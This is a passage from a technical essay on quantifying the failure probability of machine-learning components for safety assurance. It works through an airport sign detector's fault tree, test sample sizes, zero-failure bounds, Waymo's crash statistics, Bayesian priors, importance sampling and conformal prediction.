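All of this applies to conventional software too. A program with a bug is also a fixed function that receives unpredictable inputs, and software engineers have long tested programs against operational profiles. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the same formula for classifiers and regard the result as a natural extension of the probability of failure on demand.

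Using the frequency as a basic event in a fault tree places two more requirements on the profile. It has to describe the moments when the safety function must act. Most of the blade camera's images show an empty bench, and a network that handles those perfectly may still be poor at detecting hands. The profile must also stay the same for as long as the calculation is meant to apply. Pai accepts that the input distribution can drift, and ties the failure probability to a period over which engineers expect the distribution to be stable.

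It is easy to take event probabilities from the wrong operational profile. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) gives a fault tree for the control software of an autonomous Renault Mégane, with event probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.002. These come from experiments under nominal conditions, but the scenario with the highest rating, ASIL D, is a one-lane road in heavy traffic and bad weather, with pedestrians trying to cross. The exact numbers may not matter much there, because the tree serves mainly as the starting point for a runtime supervisor, but they would matter in a calculation meant to show that a car is safe enough.

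### Charging model errors to the random-failure budget

If a learned model has a failure probability, part of the system's allowance for failures has to cover it. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose using the allowance for dangerous random failures, which normally goes to hardware. Braband works for Siemens Mobility, which makes rail systems, and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, which assesses them.

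They compare training to fitting a line through data points. The slope of the line depends on which points were in the sample, so it has a statistical error, which affects any decision based on the line. A neural network has far more parameters, but they also come from a sample, so they have statistical error too.

Their worked example is a SIL 1 function, which may fail on at most one demand in ten. They allocate 0.05 to hardware failures and 0.05 to the algorithm. The algorithm measures one quantity and labels an object "left" if the value is at or below a threshold and "right" otherwise. Suppose the dangerous error is to label a left object "right". If the measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, the threshold determines the probability α of this error.

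In practice, developers have to estimate the mean and standard deviation from a sample. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with a pessimistic bound that has a probability γ of being wrong. The algorithm's total is then α + 2γ, and they meet the budget of 0.05 with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

With perfect knowledge, the threshold would be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of the left objects. With estimates from 100 objects, the pessimistic bounds raise it to about 2.56 estimated standard deviations, and with 1,000 objects to about 2.13. Having less data therefore causes more of the right objects to be mislabeled as "left", because the threshold is higher. At SIL 4 the whole budget is 0.0001, and the same split would leave the algorithm only 0.00005.

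The calculation works because the example assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution, which is why Braband and Schäbe call it academic. Nobody can write down a comparable distribution for images of hands. For a real system, they require a suitable type of model, representative training data, a way to detect outliers and a justified loss function. Without these, the model may have systematic flaws, which a budget for random failures does not cover.

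They end by asking what assumptions would let someone make a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard, given only a set of points in a plane, divided into two classes, and no knowledge of how the points arose. They also ask how anyone could check those assumptions. If this is impossible even in two dimensions, they argue, at least some kinds of AI algorithm have no place in safety-related systems.

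### An airport sign detector

Pai's main example is closer to a real system. As an aircraft taxis across an airport, a neural network searches images from its forward-facing camera for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. The pilots are still the main safeguard and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted, so a failure of the alert counts as minor. In civil aviation, a minor failure condition may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours.

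*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) developed the original case study. Its fault tree allowed a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight that the network would miss a sign. This was halved on the assumption that an average flight lasts four hours and the aircraft encounters two signs. Pai keeps the resulting target of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation but corrects the tree, which had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing while the braking and warning systems are both fully operational, because the network did not detect the sign.

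Pai's fault tree follows standard aviation practice by leaving out programming errors in the conventional software. It includes the learned component's failures as a basic event representing insufficient performance. Pai acknowledges that this departs from the convention of reserving basic events for hardware.

The network examines 12 images in a row and records a detection or a miss for each. The post-processing confirms the sign if at least 6 of the 12 are detections, in any order, so it fails to confirm a sign that the network misses in 7 or more images.

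To turn the target into a requirement for the network, Pai assumes that each image is an independent trial with the same miss probability *p*. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images the network misses. For seven misses there are 792 ways. With *p* = 0.1, the terms are:

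| Images missed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | 0.0000502 |

The total is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of what the target allows. It would reach the full 2 in 10,000 at a miss rate of about 12.4%. Pai therefore treats 12.4% as the ceiling for the network's true miss rate and requires the network to miss at most 10% of images in testing.

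These are undemanding figures for a network. A network that misses one image in ten can apparently be part of a function that misses only one sign in 20,000, because the voting rule compensates for missed images. If the rule required five detections, the network could miss about 17% of images, while a rule of seven would allow only about 8%. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for something that is not a sign to trigger an alert, however. Pai's calculation does not cover such false alerts, which is why Pai says the current requirements are too optimistic.

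Pai also connects the failure probability to a model's *generalisation error*, a standard machine-learning measure of its expected loss on new inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the generalisation error equals the failure probability in the formula above. A safety engineer can therefore state the requirement in terms the network's developers already use. Here it is a recall of at least 0.9 on the test data, which means the network detects at least 90% of the signs in those images.

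### The 26,393 samples and the earlier Poisson version

A test measures the miss rate on a sample, and the true rate may be higher. To limit the difference, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of independent samples needed as

number of samples ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true rate, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger gap. Pai sets δ to 1 in 1,000. The required test result (0.1) and the ceiling (0.124) are 0.024 apart, and Pai uses half of this as a safety margin, so ε = 0.012. The formula then gives 26,393 samples.

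Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so the sample size it gives is pessimistic. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative. With the same margins and a true miss rate of about 0.1, it gives roughly 6,800 samples. Halving ε quadruples the sample size under Hoeffding's formula.

Whether the samples are independent matters more than the choice of formula. Twelve consecutive images of one sign are not independent. If a tester counts only one image per approach to a sign, collecting 26,393 samples at two signs per flight takes about 13,200 flights. Even then, the samples establish only the miss rate per image, not that the complete function misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000.

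Dmitriev and colleagues had arrived at a looser requirement, using a Poisson distribution with a threshold of five detections and allowing a miss rate of 0.19. The Poisson distribution is a good approximation for rare events among many trials, but here there are only twelve trials and misses are fairly common. It also gives some probability to 13 misses, which is impossible in twelve trials. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. With their threshold and miss rate, the binomial gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the target that Pai uses.

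### Twelve images of the same sign

Correcting the distribution changes the result by a factor of two. The assumption that the images are independent can change it much more.

The case study assumes a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at up to 6 m/s² and detection from no more than 85 metres away. At full speed the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to detect the sign. All twelve images therefore show the same sign, in the same light, through the same lens. If the sign is faded or hidden by a raindrop in the first image, it probably still is in the twelfth.

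Two networks can both miss the sign in 10% of images on average. One might miss every sign at that rate, while the other never detects 1% of signs, perhaps because they are faded, and misses the rest about 9.1% of the time.

| | Misses spread evenly | 1% of signs always missed |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate for 99% of signs | 10% | 9.1% |
| Miss rate for the other 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Average miss rate per image | 10% | 10% |
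| Signs not confirmed | 0.5 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |

The second network fails about 50 times as often as the target allows and 200 times as often as the binomial formula predicts. A tester who measures only the average miss rate cannot distinguish the two networks.

If the network misses ordinary signs at a rate of 0.1 per image, the target allows only about one sign in 6,700 that the network misses in every image. At that proportion, a test with 26,393 independent samples would contain about four such signs, which would raise the measured miss rate by little more than 0.0001.

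Pai concedes that the independence assumption is false. The images form a time series from a single camera, so the network's outputs are correlated. Pai argues that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements and cannot be used to verify them. Testers must check the finished component against every requirement, including the limit of 2 in 10,000, on realistic, correlated image sequences.

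This division of labour is reasonable, because the developers need a target before there is a network to test, and 0.1 is a sensible first guess. But Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between perfect and consistently wrong behaviour, and that any component verified against the requirements will therefore meet the target. The second network in the table is a counterexample if the testers check only the miss rate per image. If they also check the limit per taxi operation, the claim is true by definition. Either way, the safety of the system depends on testing complete sequences, which takes much more work than testing single images.

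One of Pai's requirements limits the share of missed images in a sequence to 18.7%, one standard deviation above the expected 10%. In a sequence of twelve, this allows two misses. The limit is too strict if it applies to every sequence, because even a network that missed images independently at a rate of 0.1 would exceed it in about 11% of sequences. It would be more useful to look at how misses are distributed across sequences. Under the binomial model, a sequence with twelve misses should practically never occur, so even a few in a test would be a clear warning.

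### Khlaaf's objection to hardware techniques

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) rejects applying hardware techniques, including fault trees and FMEA, to AI. These techniques assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help find the design problems that cause the failures. Learned models add another difficulty because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. Khlaaf considers their failure probabilities an open problem and recommends assessing the risk of the whole system within a defined ODD.

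Whether the measurement is feasible depends on the target. Ordinary testing is more than enough to measure a miss rate of 0.1 per image, but it can't measure a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, because the test hours required increase as the target shrinks.

The claim that such numbers hide design faults is more convincing. Suppose that before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers had drawn a fault tree with "pedestrian not detected" as a basic event and measured its frequency in test drives. Even an accurate frequency would not have included the error in the crash, because the software detected the woman but mispredicted her path. A measured frequency for "car does not brake for a pedestrian" would have included it, but only to the extent that people had crossed away from crosswalks during the test drives.

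The faded signs show the same problem inside a single basic event. Failures on these signs reflect a systematic fault, probably caused by a gap in the training data, and an average of 10% hides it. Braband and Schäbe illustrate the general danger with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have nearly identical summary statistics and the same fitted line, but a plot shows that one is curved, one contains an outlier, and one has a slope determined by a single extreme point.

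However, leaving the network out of the fault tree in effect assigns its failure a probability of zero. Engineers accept this for conventional software because it is developed using prescribed techniques. Khlaaf points out that many of those techniques, such as static analysis and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to learned models. A probability of zero is therefore even harder to justify for a network than for a conventional program, and a rough estimate is better than an implicit claim that the network never fails.

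Khlaaf's objection is therefore a good reason not to use a fault tree as the only analysis, but a weaker reason to keep learned models out of fault trees. Engineers can also make a systematic fault easier to see by splitting the basic event. Instead of "sign not confirmed", the tree could have an OR gate over "faded sign not confirmed", "sign in low sun not confirmed" and "ordinary sign not confirmed", each with its own test data. For the second network in the table, faded signs would account for more than 99% of the failures, so engineers would know what to fix. This works only if someone has thought of faded signs, so the tree still depends on the hazard analysis that precedes it.

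*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, relies less on any single number. It covers a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues identify failures separately for the whole system, the subsystem that perceives the runway and the network inside it. They then use structured arguments to link the network's accuracy, robustness and data to the hazards for the aircraft. They agree with Khlaaf that analysing a model in isolation is not enough.

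### From a HAZOP to a cell-by-cell estimate

Pai starts with a target and works down to a requirement, without testing a network. Dong and colleagues also work upwards from trained networks. Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a planned route, inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks, and docks in a cage. A neural network has to recognise six kinds of object during the mission.

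The analysis begins with a HAZOP. For the data flow from object detection to path planning, the guide phrase "wrong value" corresponds to a misclassified object. Possible consequences include erratic navigation, a collision and a failed inspection. The proposed countermeasures include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping a greater distance when the network is uncertain.

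A HAZOP table cannot be converted directly into a fault tree, because one deviation may have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore first write out each scenario as a chain of events. In one chain, an object is misclassified, the error passes through the vehicle's other software, and the vehicle fails to keep a safe distance. Each chain becomes one path in the tree, and logic gates connect the paths. Engineers can then divide the tolerable probability of the top event among the basic events, and retrain the network if its failure probability exceeds its share.

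The fault tree shows how a misclassification could endanger the equipment, but the study sets no numerical target for the top event, so the tree does not show how many misclassifications would be acceptable. Dong and colleagues suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark. They note that such performance data may be lacking and urge operators and manufacturers to start collecting it.

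To estimate the number that do occur, they divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

P(misclassification) = Σ P(cell) × P(error within the cell), summed over all cells

This is Pai's formula with cells in place of single inputs. The operational profile supplies the first factor. To estimate the second, a program generates many slightly altered inputs within the cell and counts how many the model gets wrong. The cells must be small enough that all inputs in one cell have the same correct label. Otherwise the program could not identify the errors.

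Dong and colleagues first tried this on a Siemens Mobility challenge that closely resembles the one in Braband and Schäbe's paper. In the challenge, each point in a square belongs to one of two classes. They used 62,500 cells for this problem and also tested two similar data sets of their own.

| Data set | Error rate on test data | Cell-by-cell estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 3.7 |
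| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 9.7 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 1.5 |

These results deserve some suspicion. The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If they do, the error rate on the test data directly estimates the failure probability, and the two columns should roughly agree. But the cell-by-cell estimate is lower in all three cases, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the robustness of the classifiers, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the output.

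Another likely cause is the treatment of empty cells, which contain no labelled data. The program assigns each one the label that the classifier gives most often there, so if the classifier is consistently wrong in a cell, the program counts its answers as correct. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is widest for the sparse set. Chance may also contribute if the test sets were small.

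For the Siemens challenge, the paper reports a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper confidence bound of 0.004899. That bound fits the paper's formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the upper bound should be about 0.009.

Images have too many cells to examine, so they need a different procedure. Each image from the underwater vehicle has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. Dong and colleagues trained a second neural network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the operational profile in this smaller space. They then tested a random sample of small regions around existing images and weighted the results by the profile.

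They compared two versions of the object detector. One had ordinary training, and the other had *adversarial training*, in which developers replace the training images with versions altered to mislead the network. The estimated probability of misclassification was lower after adversarial training, but so was the average precision (a common score for object detectors, with a maximum of 1) on the unaltered test images. It fell from 0.917 to 0.854, and for the docking cage it fell from 0.911 to 0.715. The choice of network therefore depends on which measure the safety requirement uses.

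A second case study used a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and from 0.990 to 0.520 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that a loss this large can make the network less reliable overall, even if it is more robust to altered images.

They state seven assumptions behind their estimates. All of them could fail for the blade camera:

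| Assumption | How it could fail for the blade camera |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are a minimum distance apart, and the existing data show how far | A fingertip in a sleeve differs from an empty sleeve by only a few pixels |
| The data follow the operational profile | Developers deliberately collected extra images of rare gloves |
| All inputs in a small cell share one correct label | The cells are too large because of an error in the minimum distance |
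| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | The network misses every blue glove |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | A flickering lamp makes some brightness levels more common |
| The error rates and probabilities of the cells are independent unknowns | One gap in the training images causes errors in many cells |
| For images, the random choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty | The compressed pictures give a poor estimate of the profile |

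Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is hard to justify in practice, and that training data often do not match the operational profile because developers balance the categories. They consider this mismatch manageable, since engineers can reweight the data or add simulated images.

The assumption about random guessing is the most worrying for safety. Suppose the cells that cover blue gloves contain no labelled images, and the network outputs "no hand" throughout them. The program then takes "no hand" as the correct label and estimates an error rate of zero there. Dong and colleagues suggest having people label the inputs in such regions, but someone has to find those regions first.

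## How much safety testing and operating experience can demonstrate

The airport sign detector must not miss a sign in more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The most direct way to check this is to taxi past signs and count the misses. Even if there are none, the true probability of a miss may not be zero, so testers need to know how many successful operations are enough to show that the detector meets this limit.

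### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, testers choose *n* so that a system exactly at the target would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. For a failure rate λ per hour, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 0.05 at *t* ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

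The sign detector therefore needs about 15,000 failure-free taxi operations. Demonstrating a rate of one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, the upper limit of SIL 4, takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for a single device.

A 95% confidence level means that a system that misses the target would pass the test at most one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% probability that the system meets the target, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

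Good systems often fail this test. In Pai's idealised calculation, the detector leaves 0.5 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, which is four times better than required, yet it would complete 15,000 operations without a miss only about 47% of the time. Testers can allow a few failures in exchange for a longer test:

| Failures allowed | Operations needed | Chance that the idealised detector passes |
|---|---|---|
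| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 87% |

They have to fix the number in advance. If they extend the test after each failure until the result looks acceptable, the confidence is no longer 95%.

Testing whole operations also exposes the network that never detects 1% of signs, because it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the first 300 operations.

### What the count takes for granted

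The bound assumes that the test inputs are representative of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, stress that this is demanding, because testers must draw cases at random from an accurate operational profile and reproduce the real environment in the test set-up. For example, fifteen thousand operations at airports with freshly painted signs provide little evidence about performance on faded ones.

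The trials must also be independent. Suppose an aircraft taxis past the same 40 signs throughout the test. The light and weather vary, but the test still covers only 40 signs. If 1% of all signs are too faded for the detector to recognize, there is a 67% chance that none of them is among the 40, and the detector could then pass all 15,000 operations.

The system, including its parameters, camera and post-processing, must stay the same during and after the test. If it is updated, the earlier evidence may no longer fully apply. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even without an update, a system's behaviour can change as it accumulates internal state.

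Finally, testers must notice every failure, but a missing alert may leave no trace if the pilots see the sign themselves and stop. If testers notice only half of the missing alerts, 15,000 operations without a recorded failure support a limit of 4 failures per 10,000 operations instead of 2. Testers could find the missing alerts by comparing the alerts with the aircraft's position on a map of all the signs.

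### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

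Extrapolating from the fall in failure rate as bugs are fixed does not help shorten this testing, even if the trend continues perfectly. Engineers make such projections with a *reliability growth model*. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. At ten inputs per second, the target is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The model predicted that reaching it would require removing 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

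Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a failure-free test says about the future. Suppose that, before the test, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* failure-free hours is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

For *s* = *t*, this probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of a thousand more, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion first. The system may be that reliable, but nobody could establish it by testing in time.

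According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although Part 7 states that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating their one-in-a-billion target would take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs per second, but only 1.3 years for one with one input per day. They considered the exception irrelevant to flight control. It is more relevant to a protective function that acts once a year, if engineers can produce realistic demands on a test bench and know the right response to each.

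### What driverless cars have demonstrated

Learned models have more operating experience in road traffic than in any other safety-critical role. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. Given 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars.

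Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost reached the first figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US cities through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
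|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The data are now sufficient for all three outcomes. Chance could easily have made the count of three serious crashes several higher or lower, but that count is compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine, so the reduction is at least about 85% if the human benchmark is right. The comparison is still unresolved for some types of crash. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

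It is also unresolved whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and Waymo does not report deaths separately for this reason. The US rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so average drivers would have caused three or four deaths over Waymo's distance. Even zero deaths would therefore be barely statistically significant, and a single death would make the comparison inconclusive. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets.

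Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. Their comparison with human drivers at 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports. In an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) read the description of every crash that operators of highly automated vehicles had reported to the federal government from mid-2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This excluded the many scrapes that a company must report but a private driver would ignore. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard per mile than human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the result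 is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Part of the injury reduction may come from empty seats. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that nobody was inside the vehicle in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the 28% to 44%, so occupancy explains about 42% of the gap. Empty seats lower the share of crashes that injure someone, but not the number of crashes. Waymo's airbag figures are a useful cross-check because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and these figures show the same 82% reduction.

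Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. An insurance study that Waymo cites weakens this objection, because it found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo over 25 million miles than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the same article that aggregate dashboards can make unusual cases look less important. The example of the faded signs makes his criticism harder to dismiss.

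The record is also not a test in the strict sense, because Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. The total shows that its fleet has so far had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it does not bound the failure rate of the current version, which has driven only a fraction of those miles.

### Starting from prior confidence

Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to someone who knows nothing about the system beforehand. *Conservative Bayesian inference* adds prior confidence. Suppose that reviews of the design and construction justify a probability θ that the system contains no faults at all. For the remaining probability, 1 − θ, the method assumes whichever failure probability *p* makes the prediction worst. After *n* failure-free trials, the probability of another *m* is then at least the smallest value, over all *p*, of

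[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^(*n* + *m*)] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

For large *n* the results are:

| Prior confidence in no faults (θ) | At least this chance of another *n* failure-free trials | At least this chance of another 10*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the 95% case to argue that *n* good hours make another 10*n* likely. They combine this with *bootstrapping*, in which experience from each period supports assurance for the next. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing would cover that year. Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience but, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, accepts it when there is justified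 prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby concede his point that early users bear more risk, but consider this acceptable if the initial risk is tolerable.

The table also shows that nearly all the assurance comes from the prior confidence and little from the testing. Someone who is 95% sure that a system has no faults already believes there is at least a 95% chance that it will never fail. The test raises the probability of no failures in the next 10*n* trials to 96.4%.

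That is a serious obstacle for learned models. Bloomfield and Rushby think the understanding needed for such confidence is currently infeasible for machine learning. The sign detector's network certainly has faults, since its developers expect it to miss up to one image in ten. A more modest prior might be that the failure probability is probably below some small number. Dong and colleagues propose getting such a prior from their cell-by-cell method, but the method's estimates were up to ten times lower than the error rates on test data, so a prior based on them could be far too optimistic.

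### Simulating the rare cases

A simulator can run many more operations than an airport can, and it can concentrate on the dangerous ones. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is faded, and the detector misses 10% of faded signs and none of the others. It then misses 1 sign in 10,000, so an ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to produce 100 failures.

With *importance sampling*, engineers deliberately make half of the simulated signs faded. This is 500 times the real proportion, so they give each failure on a faded sign a weight of 1/500:

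estimate = (sum of the weights of all failures) ÷ (number of runs)

In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 signs are faded and the detector misses about 100 of them. The estimate is (100 × 0.002) ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000, with about the same statistical precision as the estimate from the million ordinary runs.

This reduction in testing depends on knowing how common faded signs are. If the real proportion is 3 in 1,000, the true failure probability is three times the estimate. The engineers must also have thought of every important condition. If raindrops on the lens cause misses but the simulations never include them, the estimate omits those failures, however many simulations are run.

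Simulated signs must also affect the network as real ones do. Comparing simulation and reality across ordinary operations is an inefficient way to check this, because showing that they disagree in fewer than 1 in 10,000 operations would take about 30,000 real operations, twice as many as testing the detector directly. Validating the simulator separately for each rare condition works better. If only one sign in 1,000 is faded, the simulator can be wrong about 10% of faded signs and those errors will affect no more than 1 in 10,000 signs overall. A few dozen approaches to real faded signs could reveal an error rate much larger than 10%. This is probably the most practical way to reduce testing, though it again relies on a complete list of conditions.

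Simulation is already informative when a system is far from its target. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even if the simulator were off by a factor of ten, the system would still be far worse than a human driver, but an error that large would change the conclusion for a system near the human rate.

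Waymo has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths from its road record, so it has studied them in simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it excludes those that only a computer would cause, such as the Tempe crash, in which that car's software kept discarding its tracking history.

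### Leading indicators

Near misses, hard braking and minor collisions happen much more often than deaths, so engineers can measure their rates sooner. These events can serve as *leading indicators*, early signs of more serious harm. But to estimate the rate of serious harm from them, engineers must assume that the ratio of these events to serious harm is stable.

Waymo's figures suggest that the ratio of airbag crashes to serious crashes among human drivers does not apply to automated vehicles. The human benchmark has about 7.5 airbag crashes for each crash that causes serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 80 airbag crashes would correspond to about 11 serious crashes, but there were about 3. The ratio overestimated serious crashes here, perhaps partly because many of the cars were empty. It would underestimate them for software that rarely has minor collisions but fails to brake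 at high speed in an unusual situation.

Leading indicators, such as a rise in near misses, are more dependable as warnings than as estimates of how many deaths to expect. They can prompt an investigation even when that number is unknown. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect.

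### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It works with any model, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

The developers take *n* calibration examples that they did not use for training. For each one, they compute a score that is higher the worse the model's output fits the correct answer. They sort the scores and use the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. Then

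P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The proof requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the *n* calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all *n* + 1 scores.

For the sign detector, α is 2 in 10,000, and the smallest possible calibration set has 4,999 approaches to signs. The threshold is the worst of their scores. A new approach has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of scoring worse than all of them. If the system alerts the crew whenever the prediction set contains "sign", it therefore appears to meet the target with about a third of the 15,000 operations.

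The guarantee is weaker, though, because it is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. For about 37% of such sets, the detector would miss more than 2 signs in 10,000. Reducing this share to 5% takes about 15,000 approaches, the same number that the zero-failure bound requires. Conformal prediction therefore does not avoid the need for large samples, and a limit of 1 in 100 million would need at least 100 million calibration examples.

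A system can also meet the guarantee while giving useless answers. If one calibration sign was almost white, the threshold may be so lenient that the system flags possible signs everywhere and constantly alerts the crew. Because the coverage is an average over inputs, the system can still miss every sign of a rare type.

Exchangeability is a slightly weaker requirement than independence, but it fails for the same practical reasons. For example, signs photographed in summer are not exchangeable with signs under snow. The method is therefore most useful for tuning how cautious a component should be in conditions its developers have sampled well.

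### Comparison with the SIL bands

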